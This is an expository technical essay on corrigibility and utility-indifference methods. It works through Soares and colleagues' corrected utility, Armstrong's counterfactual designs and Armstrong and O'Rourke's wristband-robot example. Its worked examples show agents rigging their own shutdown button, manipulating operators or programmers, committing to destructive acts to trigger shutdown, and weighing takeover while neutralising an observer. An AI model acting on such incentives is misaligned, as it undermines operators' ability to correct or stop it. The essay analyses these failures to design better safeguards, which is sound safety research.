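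By Theorem 5, the corrected agent acts exactly like an agent with utility U_N that believes nobody will press the button, until it makes its observation. If it then observes no press, it goes on acting like an agent with utility U_N. This second claim follows directly from the definition of U. The first holds because the corrected agent values each first action at v_N, as would an agent with utility U_N that was certain no press was coming. That agent would rule out every observation that includes a press and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, which gives v_N.

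*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes a casino game that works this way. A gambler divides 100 dollars between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler gets. Before the toss, the attendant adjusts the amount in the blue box to match the red one. A gambler who puts 60 dollars in the red box is sure to get 60 dollars, so the best plan is to put all 100 there and ignore the blue box. The red box corresponds to the corrected agent's future without a button press.

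These theorems show that the agent meets two of the five requirements set by Soares and colleagues: it shuts down when someone presses the button, and otherwise it maximises U_N, at least on one reading of "otherwise". Soares and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent still has an incentive to prevent or cause a press, although the theorems seem to rule this out.

### The coin and the arm

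Suppose the agent observes the result of a coin toss and whether the shutdown button was pressed. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever the agent does. The agent can either watch the toss or build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the absence of a press gives no information about the coin, so the value of watching is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so conditioning on no press makes heads certain. The value of building the arm is therefore 1 × 10 + 0 × 0, or 10, and the agent builds it.

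If a press always yields 3 under U_S, the sums for each side of the coin are:

| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 0 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Expected utility | 5 | **10** |

The agent knows that the arm has no effect on the coin, and it correctly puts the chance of heads at one half. The arm still raises the agent's expected utility because the correction makes a press worth as much as the average future without a press, and the arm has removed all the bad futures from that average.

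The agent's choice follows directly from Theorem 4, because building the arm raises v_N from 5 to 10. The theorem rules out giving up v_N to change the chance of a press, but it doesn't stop the agent from raising v_N by making the press depend on bad news. If building the arm used up k units of U_N, v_N would be 10 − k, so the agent would give up as much as 5 units for a device that does nothing except shut it down half the time. When Soares and colleagues defined manipulative actions as ones that reduce U_N, they cautioned that many manipulative actions would not fit the definition.

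The incentive can also work against the button. Suppose there is already an arm that presses it when the coin lands heads. No press then implies tails, so leaving the arm in place is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5. Soares and colleagues think this could be disastrous outside the toy example. The programmers might want to shut the agent down just when it achieves something that U_N rates very highly. The agent would have a reason to change the programmers so that they no longer reacted in that way. An agent that can't reach its own button might also commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people would press the button for it. (Near the end of this discussion the paper calls heads the unlucky result, a slip for tails.)

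The agent may not need to build anything, because operators already tend to switch a machine off when things go wrong. Suppose a safe plan is worth 7. A risky plan is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with even chances, so its true expected value is 5. The operators never press the button after a success, but they press it after 90 per cent of failures. The probability of success without a press is then 0.5, and the probability of failure without a press is 0.05. Given no press, the plan has succeeded with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 91 per cent, so the corrected agent values it at about 9.1 and chooses it over the safe plan.

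Better supervision makes this worse. If the operators miss every failure, the agent correctly values the risky plan at 5. Once they catch more than about 57 per cent of failures, it prefers the risky plan to the safe one, and if they catch 99 per cent, it values the risky plan at 9.9. This seems a more serious objection than the one involving the arm, because it requires only a risky project and competent operators, without any scheming by the agent or unusual equipment.

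### The lottery objection again

The arm closely resembles the lottery ticket example from the 2010 discussion of Armstrong's proposal. In the simpler version that the reader raised first, an agent buys a ticket and kills itself if the ticket loses. The reply was that indifference makes the agent value losing and dying the same as losing and surviving, not winning and surviving, so dying gains it nothing.

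The reader agreed that an agent that had already lost would gain nothing by dying. The plan was for the agent to commit before the draw. When it evaluates the commitment, it survives only in futures where it has won, so a correction based on the average of those futures makes the plan as good as winning. The arm is such a commitment because it presses the button without a further decision by the agent.

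Armstrong's answer, which satisfied the reader, depended on a quantum measurement after the draw. The formula of Soares and colleagues has no such measurement. Its event is the button press itself, so the answer no longer applies and the reader's plan succeeds. If a helper presses the button after every losing draw, the agent again values the worthless ticket at 99.

### Comparing tails with tails

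Armstrong's 2010 construction gives 5 for both actions in the coin example. His random gate goes in the wire, so that a press almost always shuts the agent down but occasionally has no effect. The correction now compares worlds that have the same history up to the gate.

If the agent watches and nobody presses the button, no correction applies and watching is worth 5. If it builds the arm and the coin lands heads, the button again isn't pressed, and the outcome is worth 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the signal reaches the gate. The coin has landed tails whether the gate blocks the signal or lets it through. If the gate blocks it, the agent keeps running after tails, which is worth 0, so the correction makes shutdown worth 0 as well. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent prefers to watch if building it reduces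 the agent's reward at all.

Giving heads and tails separate corrections would not remove the need for the gate. Without the gate, once the agent has built a reliable arm, the bonus for tails would have to be the average of U_N over worlds with tails and no press, and there are no such worlds. With the gate, there is always some chance that the signal fails, whatever the agent arranges beforehand, so there is always a world with the same past to compare with.

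Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that with many actions and observations, f would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. This helps if the agent sees the coin before the press and the arm sometimes fails. If the arm fails once in a hundred times, the history that includes tails has its own bonus of 0, and the arm is worth 5. But if a history contains only what the agent has observed, the agent can avoid this correction by shutting off its senses until after the press. Heads and tails would then share one history, and the average without a press would be 5/0.505, or about 9.9. As with the lottery ticket, only a comparison of actual histories prevents this.

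### Counterfactual expectations

Soares and colleagues liken the arm to a known fault in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect to be true after learning that the agent took it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the fault, and leave the details to later work. The agent would ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than what the world is probably like given that nobody did.

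In the coin example these questions have different answers. Once the arm exists, an agent that learns there was no press can infer that the coin landed heads. If it instead supposes that the press somehow failed to happen, the coin still has an even chance of either result. On this reading the bonus for building the arm is 5, the same as for watching.

The conditioning causes the fault, with or without a correction term. Arbital's article on utility indifference describes a rule with no correction, under which the agent weights the U_N it expects given no press by 0.75 and the U_S it expects given a press by 0.25. Because the weights are fixed, the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more likely. But if an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of striking the Earth, which U_N rates as very bad, the agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid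 strikes. The asteroid then misses in every future without a press, and the agent acts as though its commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25 per cent. The formula of Soares and colleagues ranks first actions in the same way, with weights of 1 and 0.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a version of the weighted rule that replaces conditional expectations with counterfactuals. It uses Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which sets an event by hand and cuts its links to whatever normally causes it. The agent considers the button as pressed or unpressed regardless of the asteroid, so it should see no point in linking the two. Arbital's article raises the doubt that such an agent might assign very low or zero probability to the world it is actually in, because it can no longer account for how the button and other events are correlated. The coin example shows how this could happen. With a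 reliable arm in place, tails never occurs without a press, yet the calculation for an unpressed button gives tails half the weight.

The other approach is to build the counterfactual into the mechanism that changes the AI's utility. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) proposed choosing a random event X that the AI can't manipulate and changing the AI's utility only if someone presses the button and X occurs. The counterfactual in which the change doesn't happen is then the one in which X doesn't occur, which is a definite possibility with a definite probability. His candidates for X included a chaotic process and a past result that someone has recorded but not yet revealed. The second doesn't meet the stricter standard in his 2010 report, because a recorded result is already part of the world's history.

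Nate Soares objected that this amounts to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it brings about. Armstrong replied that he meant the method for events that could have turned out differently, such as a button press, and not for an agent's reasoning about its own decisions. That restriction matters little for an off switch, because the aim is to stop the agent from treating an unpressed button as good news.

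Paul Christiano's objection in the same discussion is harder to dismiss. If X almost always occurs, the agent has to plan for a case it considers extremely unlikely, which can lead it to strange beliefs. An agent that imagines a one-in-a-billion failure of the gate may find it more probable that its whole model of the world is wrong. Christiano recommended using counterfactuals that are reasonably likely, but that would require a gate that often blocks the signal, which would make the off switch unreliable.

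He also pointed out that the agent's behaviour would depend heavily on what people do when a supposedly reliable button fails, and that they would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* treats this as a defect of the method. People want the AI to be indifferent between their choosing the new utility function and their choosing to keep the old one, not between a successful change of its utility and a botched one. But comparing those two choices makes the lottery trick possible again, because the agent can influence which one people make. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) considered compensating the agent at every action instead, so that it would expect the same return as if the action had left the chance of each choice unchanged. He found that the same trick works against this rule.

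## Rewards that depend on events the agent could influence

An agent that can tie a button press to a lottery draw can exploit any correction term built from the average future without a press. Armstrong and O'Rourke found ways to avoid this problem without compensating the agent. In the June 2018 version of their paper, they let the agent's reward depend on an event, such as a person's decision. If the agent could influence that event, they replace it with one the agent can't influence.

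*"Indifference" methods for managing agent rewards* sorts these methods by three goals, the first of which is an event-dependent reward. This makes the agent pursue one thing if an event happens and another if it doesn't, without giving it a motive to manipulate the event. The second goal, effective disbelief, makes the agent act as if an event could not happen. The third, seamless transition, makes the agent pursue one reward wholeheartedly up to a given moment and then switch to another. Only seamless transition needs a correction term, which is a one-off corrective reward at the switch. The paper therefore gives compensation a smaller role than Armstrong's earlier forum post *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, which suggested that all indifference results could be seen as corrective rewards.

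### The wristband robot

The paper's running example is a robot at an event where only some guests are mature enough to drink. For each guest, the robot first gives a wristband, withholds one, or checks the guest's ID and gives a wristband only if the guest is mature. Later it decides whether to serve the guest a drink.

Half of the guests are mature. The robot can see whether a guest looks mature, and this appearance is accurate two times in three. Between the robot's two actions, there is a 1 per cent chance that a human checks the guest's ID. If the wristband decision was wrong, the human corrects it and the robot gets a penalty. The robot then sees whether the guest has a wristband and whether it got a penalty.

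The robot's reward has two parts:

R_a = −I_p − I_i

R_d = I_d × I_w − I_d × (1 − I_w)

Each I is an indicator variable, equal to 1 if the event it stands for happened and 0 if it didn't. I_p stands for a penalty, I_i for an ID check by the robot, I_d for a drink and I_w for a wristband. The robot loses 1 for a penalty and 1 for checking an ID. It gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

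The designer wants mature guests to get wristbands and guests with wristbands to get drinks. But a robot that maximises R_a + R_d gives everyone a wristband. Half of the guests are immature and a human catches one in a hundred of them, so the robot loses 1 on 1/200 of all guests and gains 1 on the other 199/200. Its average reward is 99/100 per guest.

If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look mature, it earns nothing from the half who don't. When a human finds that one of those guests is mature, the penalty and the reward for the drink cancel out. Of the guests who look mature, a third are immature and a human catches one in a hundred of those, so the robot averages 299/300 − 1/300 on this half. Over all guests, its average is 149/300, about half of what it gets by giving everyone a wristband. Checking every ID is worse, with an average of −1/2.

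The robot hasn't misunderstood anything. It earns more when guests have wristbands, and it's the one handing them out.

### Riggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the robot's surroundings with a world model, which contains the possible states of the world, the observations the agent might make and the actions it can take. It also gives the probability of each starting state, of each next state after an action, and of each observation in a given state. The world model is a partially observable Markov decision process (the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings) without a reward function. The interaction ends after n turns. A reward function assigns a number to each complete history, meaning one that covers all n turns.

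The agent knows the world model. If its estimate of the model differs from the truth, the designer has to use that estimate in all the calculations, since the agent will act on it.

For any event X, the indicator I_X gives each complete history h_n a number between 0 and 1, the probability that X happened given everything the agent saw and did. Earlier on, after a partial history h, the agent can only form an expectation, which depends on its policy π:

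I_X^π(h) = Σ μ(h_n | h, π) × I_X(h_n)

The sum is over complete histories, and μ(h_n | h, π) is the probability the world model gives to h_n if the agent follows π from h onwards. X is unriggable if, after every history, this expectation is the same for all policies. Otherwise it is riggable.

Whether a guest has a wristband is a riggable event. If the robot always gives one, the probability is 199/200. If it always withholds one, the probability is 1/200, since a human will still give wristbands to the mature guests who get checked. Whether a guest is mature is unriggable. The robot can learn about it, and a mature appearance raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, but no action by the robot changes the expected value of its later estimates.

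Given events X_0, X_1 and so on, at most one of which can happen, the compound reward is

R = I_X0 × R_0 + I_X1 × R_1 + …

where R_i is the reward the agent should pursue if X_i happens. If the events are unriggable, the agent can't shift weight from a hard reward to an easy one, because the expected weights are out of its hands. If they are riggable, it can. R_d is a compound reward with the wristband as its event, which is why it fails.

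*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker example of what rigging can lead to. A child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The mother will say banker, which is worth 10, and the father will say doctor, which is worth 1. Asking the mother costs 1 whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have scored higher by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice. With any riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others that lead the agent to make one.

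An agent can still have a reason to manipulate an event that is unriggable. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it plays White and earns 1 if White wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays Black and earns 1 if White doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. The event of getting the reward for a White win is unriggable because its probability is one half with or without the swap. The agent still makes the swap, because it can then earn its reward by losing whichever side it plays, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

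The stronger property they define rules this out. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal the right reward but can't alter it. In the chess example, the agent chooses how the coin determines the reward, so the process is influenceable.

### What would have happened under a default policy

One way to repair a compound reward that depends on a riggable event X is to replace X with Y, the event that X would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy π0. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this the policy counterfactual.

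The calculation has two steps. For each state s in which the world might have started, the probability of X under the default policy is

I_X(π0, s) = Σ μ(h_n | s, π0) × I_X(h_n),

summed over complete histories. The agent then averages these numbers, weighting each by how likely it considers that starting state after the history h:

I_Y(h) = Σ μ(s | h) × I_X(π0, s),

summed over starting states. (The paper prints π instead of π0 in this second formula. That must be a slip, because Y would then depend on the agent's policy again.) The agent's reward is I_Y × R_1 + (1 − I_Y) × R_0.

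Y is unriggable (Theorem 7). For any starting state, I_X(π0, s) is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy. The agent can learn more about the starting state but can't change it, and its later beliefs about that state must average to its present belief. Its later values of I_Y therefore average to the present value, whatever the agent does.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with three instructions about an envelope. If an agent's task is to maximise the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence what that reward is. If the task is to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour's time, the agent can write its own. If the task is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence what that reward is. It can still write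 its own message, but this gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The result depends on what the world model counts as part of the starting state. Suppose a coin toss later in the day determines X. If the model treats the toss as a random step after the start, every starting state gives X a probability of one half, and I_Y stays at one half even after the agent sees the coin. If the outcome of the toss is already part of the starting state, unknown to the agent, then seeing the coin settles Y. Both models give the same probability to every history under every policy, and Armstrong and O'Rourke let the designer use any model equivalent in this sense. The designer's choice can therefore change what the agent can learn about its reward without changing what it predicts.

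For the wristband robot, the default policy is to always check ID. Under that policy, a guest has a wristband exactly when the guest is mature, so Y is the event that the guest is mature. The robot now gains 1 for serving a mature guest and loses 1 for serving an immature one, with or without a wristband. It doesn't have to follow the default policy, and it never checks an ID, because doing so would reduce its reward by 1.

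If a guest looks mature, giving a wristband is worth 100/300 to this robot and withholding it is worth 98/300. Giving one carries half the risk of a penalty. It is also informative, because if a human takes the wristband away, the robot learns that the guest is immature and doesn't serve a drink it would otherwise have served. If a guest looks immature, giving a wristband is worth −2/300 and withholding it is worth 0. So the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look mature, as the designer wanted.

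Armstrong and colleagues tested this kind of repair on a small grid. A simulated agent could walk to its mother or its father to ask about its career, collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or collect a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each turn cost 0.1. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and remained split between the two careers if it asked neither. The counterfactual agent had a default policy of walking straight to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would have said. They trained both agents by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated each training run 1,000 times. Judged by the mother's answer, the policies that the agents learned earned these rewards:

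| What the agent knows at the start | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 9.5: asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.9: takes the money |
| Both will say doctor | −0.1: asks nobody and takes the money | 0.9: takes the stethoscope |
| Nothing; all four pairs of answers are equally likely | 2.45: asks the father, who is nearer | 5.0: asks the mother |

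In the first case, the standard agent goes to hear an answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, for the same reason, it avoids asking. It earns 4.9 by its own calculation, because the money still counts for half as long as it hasn't asked. In the third, the learning process is unriggable, but the agent can influence it by choosing which parent to ask. If the agents initially know only that the parents agree, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, both agents ask the father and act on his answer.

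The counterfactual agent does better partly because both agents are judged by the mother's answer, which is also the counterfactual agent's goal. If the father's answer had been right, the standard agent would have done better in the third case. But the pointless question and the refusal to ask are faults by any standard.

### The cost of the default policy

Under the policy counterfactual, the real event no longer controls the agent. The wristband robot pays attention to whether a guest is mature, and the wristband matters only as evidence of that. If the robot has withheld a wristband from a guest who looks mature, and there was no penalty, the probability that the guest is mature is still 198/298, or about 66 per cent, so the robot serves the drink even though the guest has no wristband.

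A robot that follows its best policy never gets into this position, because it would have given the guest a wristband. But suppose an organiser takes the wristband away from a guest who is old enough but already drunk. The guest's age hasn't changed, so the robot keeps serving.

This drawback probably makes the method unworkable for an off switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss two standard defaults, in which the agent either does nothing or follows a script that only finds out about X. If the default agent does nothing, operators would rarely have a reason to press the button. An agent whose reward depends on whether they would have pressed it in that case would keep working through a real press, since that press was a response to something the default agent would never have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method does not help people who want actual control over the agent.

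### Rare events that stand in for a decision

Their other repair, the causal counterfactual, is meant to keep people in control. It uses two rare events that the agent can't rig. Y_1 stands in for X, and Y_0 stands in for X not happening. The agent's reward is

I_Y0 × R_0 + I_Y1 × R_1,

so it has something to gain or lose only if one of the rare events occurs. What people decide still matters to it, because their decision is evidence about which rare event could have occurred.

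For this to work, the stand-ins have to meet several conditions. Both must be unriggable. After every history, the probability of Y_1 can't exceed the lowest probability of X that any policy could bring about, and the same goes for Y_0 and the absence of X. The proof also relies on Y_1 keeping some probability once X is certain, and on Y_1 being independent of R_1, with matching conditions for Y_0. (An earlier version of the paper guaranteed the positive probability by having the two probabilities add up to the same constant after every history. The wristband example doesn't meet that condition.)

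By Theorem 11, the agent maximises R_1 once X is certain to happen whatever the agent does, and maximises R_0 once X is certain not to happen. To prove the first case, note that the probability that X doesn't happen is zero, so the probability of Y_0 is also zero and the R_0 part of the reward disappears. By independence, the expected value of what remains is the probability of Y_1 times the expected value of R_1. The agent can't change the probability of Y_1, so it maximises R_1. If that probability is one in a million, the expected value of every option is divided by a million, and the options keep the same order.

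For the robot, the rare event is the human ID check. Y_0 is the event that a human checks a mature guest, and Y_1 is the event that a human checks an immature one. The wristband is always right after a check, so the guest always has one if Y_0 occurred and never has one if Y_1 occurred. Serving a drink gives the robot a reward of 1 if Y_0 occurred, -1 if Y_1 occurred, and 0 for the 99 per cent of guests whom no human checks.

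These labels are the reverse of those in the definition if X is "the guest has a wristband", because Y_0 is then the event that guarantees X. Lemma 18, in the paper's appendix, instead takes X to be "the guest has no wristband". R_1 is then the loss for serving a guest without a wristband and R_0 is the gain for serving a guest with one, which matches the definition.

The stand-ins satisfy the condition on probabilities exactly. However the robot behaves, at least 1/200 of the guests will end up with a wristband (the mature guests whom a human checks) and at least 1/200 will end up without one (the immature guests whom a human checks). The reward depends only on the part of the outcome that the robot cannot influence.

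Serving a guest with a wristband can only help the robot, because that guest might be a case of Y_0 but can't be a case of Y_1. If the guest has no wristband, Y_1 is possible and Y_0 is not, so serving can only hurt. The robot therefore serves only guests with wristbands, even when its own estimate favors the opposite choice. If it has withheld a wristband from a guest who looks mature, and no penalty followed, it refuses the guest a drink because there is a 1 in 298 chance that serving will reduce its reward by 1. The robot with the policy counterfactual would have served the same guest.

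The prospect of serving drinks also stops influencing the first action. Whatever the robot does at that point, it can expect to gain the probability of Y_0 from the drinks, so only R_a is left to decide between its options. The expected rewards of all three designs, in units of 1/300, are:

| Guest looks | First action | Real wristband | Policy counterfactual | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
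| Mature | Give wristband | **298** | **100** | **1** |
| Mature | Withhold it | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Mature | Check ID | −100 | −100 | −298 |
| Immature | Give wristband | **296** | −2 | −1 |
| Immature | Withhold it | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Immature | Check ID | −200 | −200 | −299 |

The numbers in the last column are small because R_d counts only when a human checks, while R_a counts in full. If the robot's reward included a penalty of 0.01 for the effort of pouring a drink, it would refuse to serve a guest who looked mature and had a wristband, since it would expect to gain only 2/299, or about 0.007. The designer could make up for this by multiplying R_d by 100, or by a million if the event had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

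### When the stand-in differs from the decision

Armstrong and O'Rourke also apply the method to a button that switches an agent from R_0 to R_1. With tiny probability, a quantum event presses the button (Y_1) or blocks it (Y_0). Otherwise, a person decides whether to press the button, and the agent does what the button indicates. The agent has no reason to influence the person, because it cares only about the quantum events.

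This approach can make the agent prepare for the wrong reward. Suppose Y_0 and Y_1 are equally likely and the agent knows that someone is about to press the button. The agent should prepare for R_1, but it gives equal weight to the world in which the person tries to press the button and fails, so it devotes half its effort to R_0.

The wristband robot doesn't have this problem because its stand-ins carry information about the guest, unlike a quantum event, which is unrelated to what people want. When a guest looks mature, for example, Y_0 is twice as likely as Y_1.

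A more serious difficulty, which Christiano raised about the random gate, is that people may react badly when a button fails. Armstrong acknowledges this in *All the indifference designs*, and in *The best value indifference method so far* he adds that people's resistance would either lower the agent's expected reward or lead it to manipulate them. This brings back part of the motive that the method was supposed to remove, although the agent would be manipulating people to prepare for an accident rather than to change their decision.

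This difficulty doesn't arise with wristbands either, because a wristband from a human inspector is the same as one from the robot, and nobody is surprised to see a guest wearing one. The example is a favourable one because a routine inspection already produces, at random, the same result that a correct decision would have. Random audits and spot checks might serve the same purpose elsewhere, but it's much harder to think of an ordinary event that stands in for an operator's decision to shut a machine down.

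### Adjusting the weights instead

*The best value indifference method so far* proposes another repair, which keeps the real event and changes how much each reward counts. Suppose R_0 and R_1 each start with a weight of one half. The agent then enters a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and arranges for people to choose R_0 if it wins and R_1 if it loses. This cuts the expected weight of R_0 to one in a million. The method compensates by changing the agent's reward after a loss to an almost even mixture of R_0 and R_1. The expected weight of each is then one half again, and the agent has changed only how those weights are spread over winning and losing.

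The drawback is that people chose R_1 and got an agent that half pursues R_0. The post acknowledges that past influence can leave the agent with a different reward from the one people want. It suggests that this will usually discourage the agent from influencing people, because the agent tends to do better when they agree with its goals. That may be true, but an agent could also get people to agree by manipulating them. The post replies that, on average, such manipulation only undoes the agent's earlier influence on them, though the people manipulated may not find that reassuring.

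The weights can also leave the range between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues give a case in which the default action always leads to a reward R, while another action leads to R or R′ with equal probability. The average has to stay at R, so their algebraic repair replaces the two results of the other action with 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and 1/2 R + 1/2 R′. Under the first, the agent gains by making things go badly according to R′, which is alarming if R′ is something people might have wanted.

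### Changing the event or adding a correction

For an event X, a compound reward has the form (1 − I_X) × R_0 + I_X × R_1, where I_X is the indicator of X. The policy and causal counterfactuals change the indicator and leave the rewards alone, so they contain no compensation. *Indifference utility functions* writes Armstrong's corrected utility in the same form, with R_1 + C in place of R_1, where C is the correction term. Here X is the event that someone presses the button and the change of utility goes through. (The post writes u and v for the two utilities.)

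For the wristband robot, a correction would have been simpler than the causal counterfactual, because it needs no stand-in events. The robot expects to gain 1 from a guest with a wristband, by serving, and 0 from a guest without one, by not serving. If the correction subtracts 1 and adds 0 whenever a guest has a wristband, both kinds of guest are worth 0 when the robot decides correctly about the drink and −1 when it doesn't. The robot then gains nothing by giving out wristbands, so only the risk of a penalty guides its first action. For a guest who looks mature, that risk is 1/300 if it gives a wristband and 2/300 if it doesn't. The corrected robot behaves just like the one with the causal counterfactual.

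The subtraction is easy here because a served drink is always worth 1. When R_0 and R_1 are complicated, the size of the correction depends on everything the agent could achieve under each, and a wrong estimate restores the agent's motive to interfere. The counterfactual methods avoid this estimate, but they need the probabilities of Y and either a trustworthy default policy or a suitable random event. They also stop the lottery trick, provided that Y is independent of the draw.

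Which method is better also depends on what the agent should do before the event. Suppose plan A is worth 10 under R_0 and nothing under R_1, while plan B is worth 7 under both. An agent with the correction term of Soares and colleagues prepares only for the case in which the event doesn't happen, so it chooses A. An agent with a causal counterfactual and equally likely stand-ins values A at 5 and B at 7 (leaving out the tiny factor common to both), so it chooses B. If the event is an emergency shutdown that will probably never come, A is the better choice, which favors the correction term. An event-dependent reward is better when the event determines which of two jobs the agent should do, because the agent should then keep both options open.

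A designer can adjust the balance by making one stand-in more likely than the other. If Y_0 is nine times as likely as Y_1, plan A is worth 9 and plan B is worth 7 on the same scale, so the agent chooses A. But the designer has to set this ratio in advance, so it can't reflect later news about what people intend.

The policy counterfactual suits an agent trying to learn what people wanted before it could influence them. The causal counterfactual is better where people need to be able to overrule the agent and a random event can reproduce the effects of their decision without surprising anyone. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Both counterfactuals require the designer to list the possible rewards beforehand, which is manageable for a stop button because there are only two options. But if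 the operators may later want to give the agent a goal nobody has thought of yet, no event can substitute for that choice, whereas a correction can be calculated after they have made it.

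## Behaving as if the event could not happen

A designer can make an agent ignore an event outside its control, such as a quantum measurement or a spot check by a stranger, by giving it a constant reward whenever the event happens. Any constant will do, and the designer doesn't need a stand-in for the event or an estimate of what the agent expects. This is Theorem 13 of Armstrong and O'Rourke, and their method for effective disbelief.

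### Why any constant works

Let Z be an unriggable event, and let z be the probability the agent assigns to Z after some history h. Because Z is unriggable, z is the same for every policy π.

An agent that considers Z impossible multiplies the probability of each complete history by 1 − I_Z and scales up what is left. The reward it expects from π is

D(π) = Σ μ(h_n | h, π) × (1 − I_Z(h_n)) × R(h_n) / (1 − z).

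Now take an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R, so that it gets c if Z happens and R otherwise. (Armstrong and O'Rourke write R′ for this combined reward.) It expects

V(π) = c × z + Σ μ(h_n | h, π) × (1 − I_Z(h_n)) × R(h_n)
= c × z + (1 − z) × D(π).

Since z doesn't depend on π, V(π) is D(π) multiplied by one fixed number, plus another fixed number. If z is below 1, the multiplier is positive, so the two agents rank all policies identically, whatever the size of c.

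The proof relies twice on Z being unriggable, once for the 1 − z in the denominator and once for the z multiplying c. If Z is riggable, both depend on the policy and the ranking of policies can change. Suppose one policy leaves the probability of Z at 0.5 and yields 10 if Z doesn't happen, while another lowers the probability to 0.1 and yields 9. An agent that disbelieves in Z prefers the first, by 10 to 9. An agent that gets c = 0 when Z happens prefers the second, by 8.1 to 5. The example of the agent that resisted shutdown when it had no payoff for shutdown has the same numbers. A fixed payoff failed in that example because the agent could influence the button.

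Replacing c with D(π) makes the equation hold for riggable events, because V(π) then equals D(π) whatever the value of z. The correction term of Soares and colleagues does this, so their agent acts as if it expects the button not to be pressed, and builds the arm that presses the button after tails.

Unriggability doesn't always stop an agent from managing the news. Suppose one hidden coin decides whether the agent gets 10 or nothing, and a second coin decides whether Z happens. The agent can rewire the device so that Z happens exactly when the first coin gives it nothing. Z is unriggable because its probability is one half either way. An agent that believes Z cannot happen values the rewiring at 10 and leaving the device alone at 5. The agent with the constant c also prefers the rewiring, which it values at c/2 + 5, compared with c/2 + 2.5 for leaving the device alone. Theorem 13 still holds,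 but both agents manage the news. To prevent this, the designer needs an event whose probability stays the same whatever happened before it.

### Betting on tails

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the theorem with a coin. An agent certain of tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that thinks the coin is fair but gets a fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because the bet can't affect its reward in that case. Here are two bets, with a constant of 100:

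| Bet | If tails | If heads | Ordinary agent | Certain of tails | Gets 100 on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| On tails | 1 | −1,000,000 | −499,999.50 | **1** | **50.50** |
| On heads | −0.01 | 1,000,000 | **499,999.995** | −0.01 | 49.995 |

The last agent risks a million to win 1, and won't spend a hundredth of a unit on an even chance of a million.

The equivalence applies to the agent's statements as well as its bets. Suppose the agent must state the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and loses reward equal to the square of its error. An ordinary agent does best by answering one half. The agent with the constant loses nothing for its error when the coin lands heads, so it does best by answering zero. It still believes the probability is one half, but an operator would have to inspect its internal estimates to find that out.

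The method is most useful in the wristband example, where the robot gave everyone a wristband because a human checked only one guest in a hundred. Let Z be the event that no human checks. If the reward is zero whenever Z happens, the robot behaves as if a human were certain to check. A robot with that belief would expect a reward of 1/3 from giving a mature-looking guest a wristband, 0 from withholding one and −1/3 from checking the ID itself. For an immature-looking guest, it would expect −1/3, 0 and −2/3. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look mature (Proposition 14), and then serves whoever has one.

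The altered reward divides all these values by 100, which doesn't change their order. It also divides any penalty the designer adds. With the causal counterfactual, a penalty of 0.01 for pouring a drink was enough to stop the robot from serving. Here the penalty shrinks in proportion to the reward for the drink, so the robot keeps serving.

### Which branch to reset

In the 99 per cent of cases where nobody checks, the robot receives the same constant utility whatever it does, so it acts as if the remaining 1 per cent were certain. In general, the agent ignores the branch where its utility is constant, however likely that branch is.

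The same is true of Armstrong's 2010 correction, which makes each class of worlds worth U(E0), so the agent ignores X. The opposite reset leaves worlds with X alone and changes the others:

- in a world in E1, u* = u;
- in a world in E0, u* = u − U(E0) + U(E1).

Each class is then worth U(E1) for any p, and the agent acts as if X were certain.

For the AI with explosives, the wrong direction would defeat the purpose. In the original direction, an open takeover attempt was worth 99 and a plan that also neutralised the observer was worth 98. In the opposite direction, the AI treats pressing the detonator as always fatal, so the open attempt is worth 0 and the longer plan is still worth 98. The AI remains indifferent to the outcome of the measurement but has a strong incentive to stop the observer from pressing the detonator.

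### Changing the prior instead

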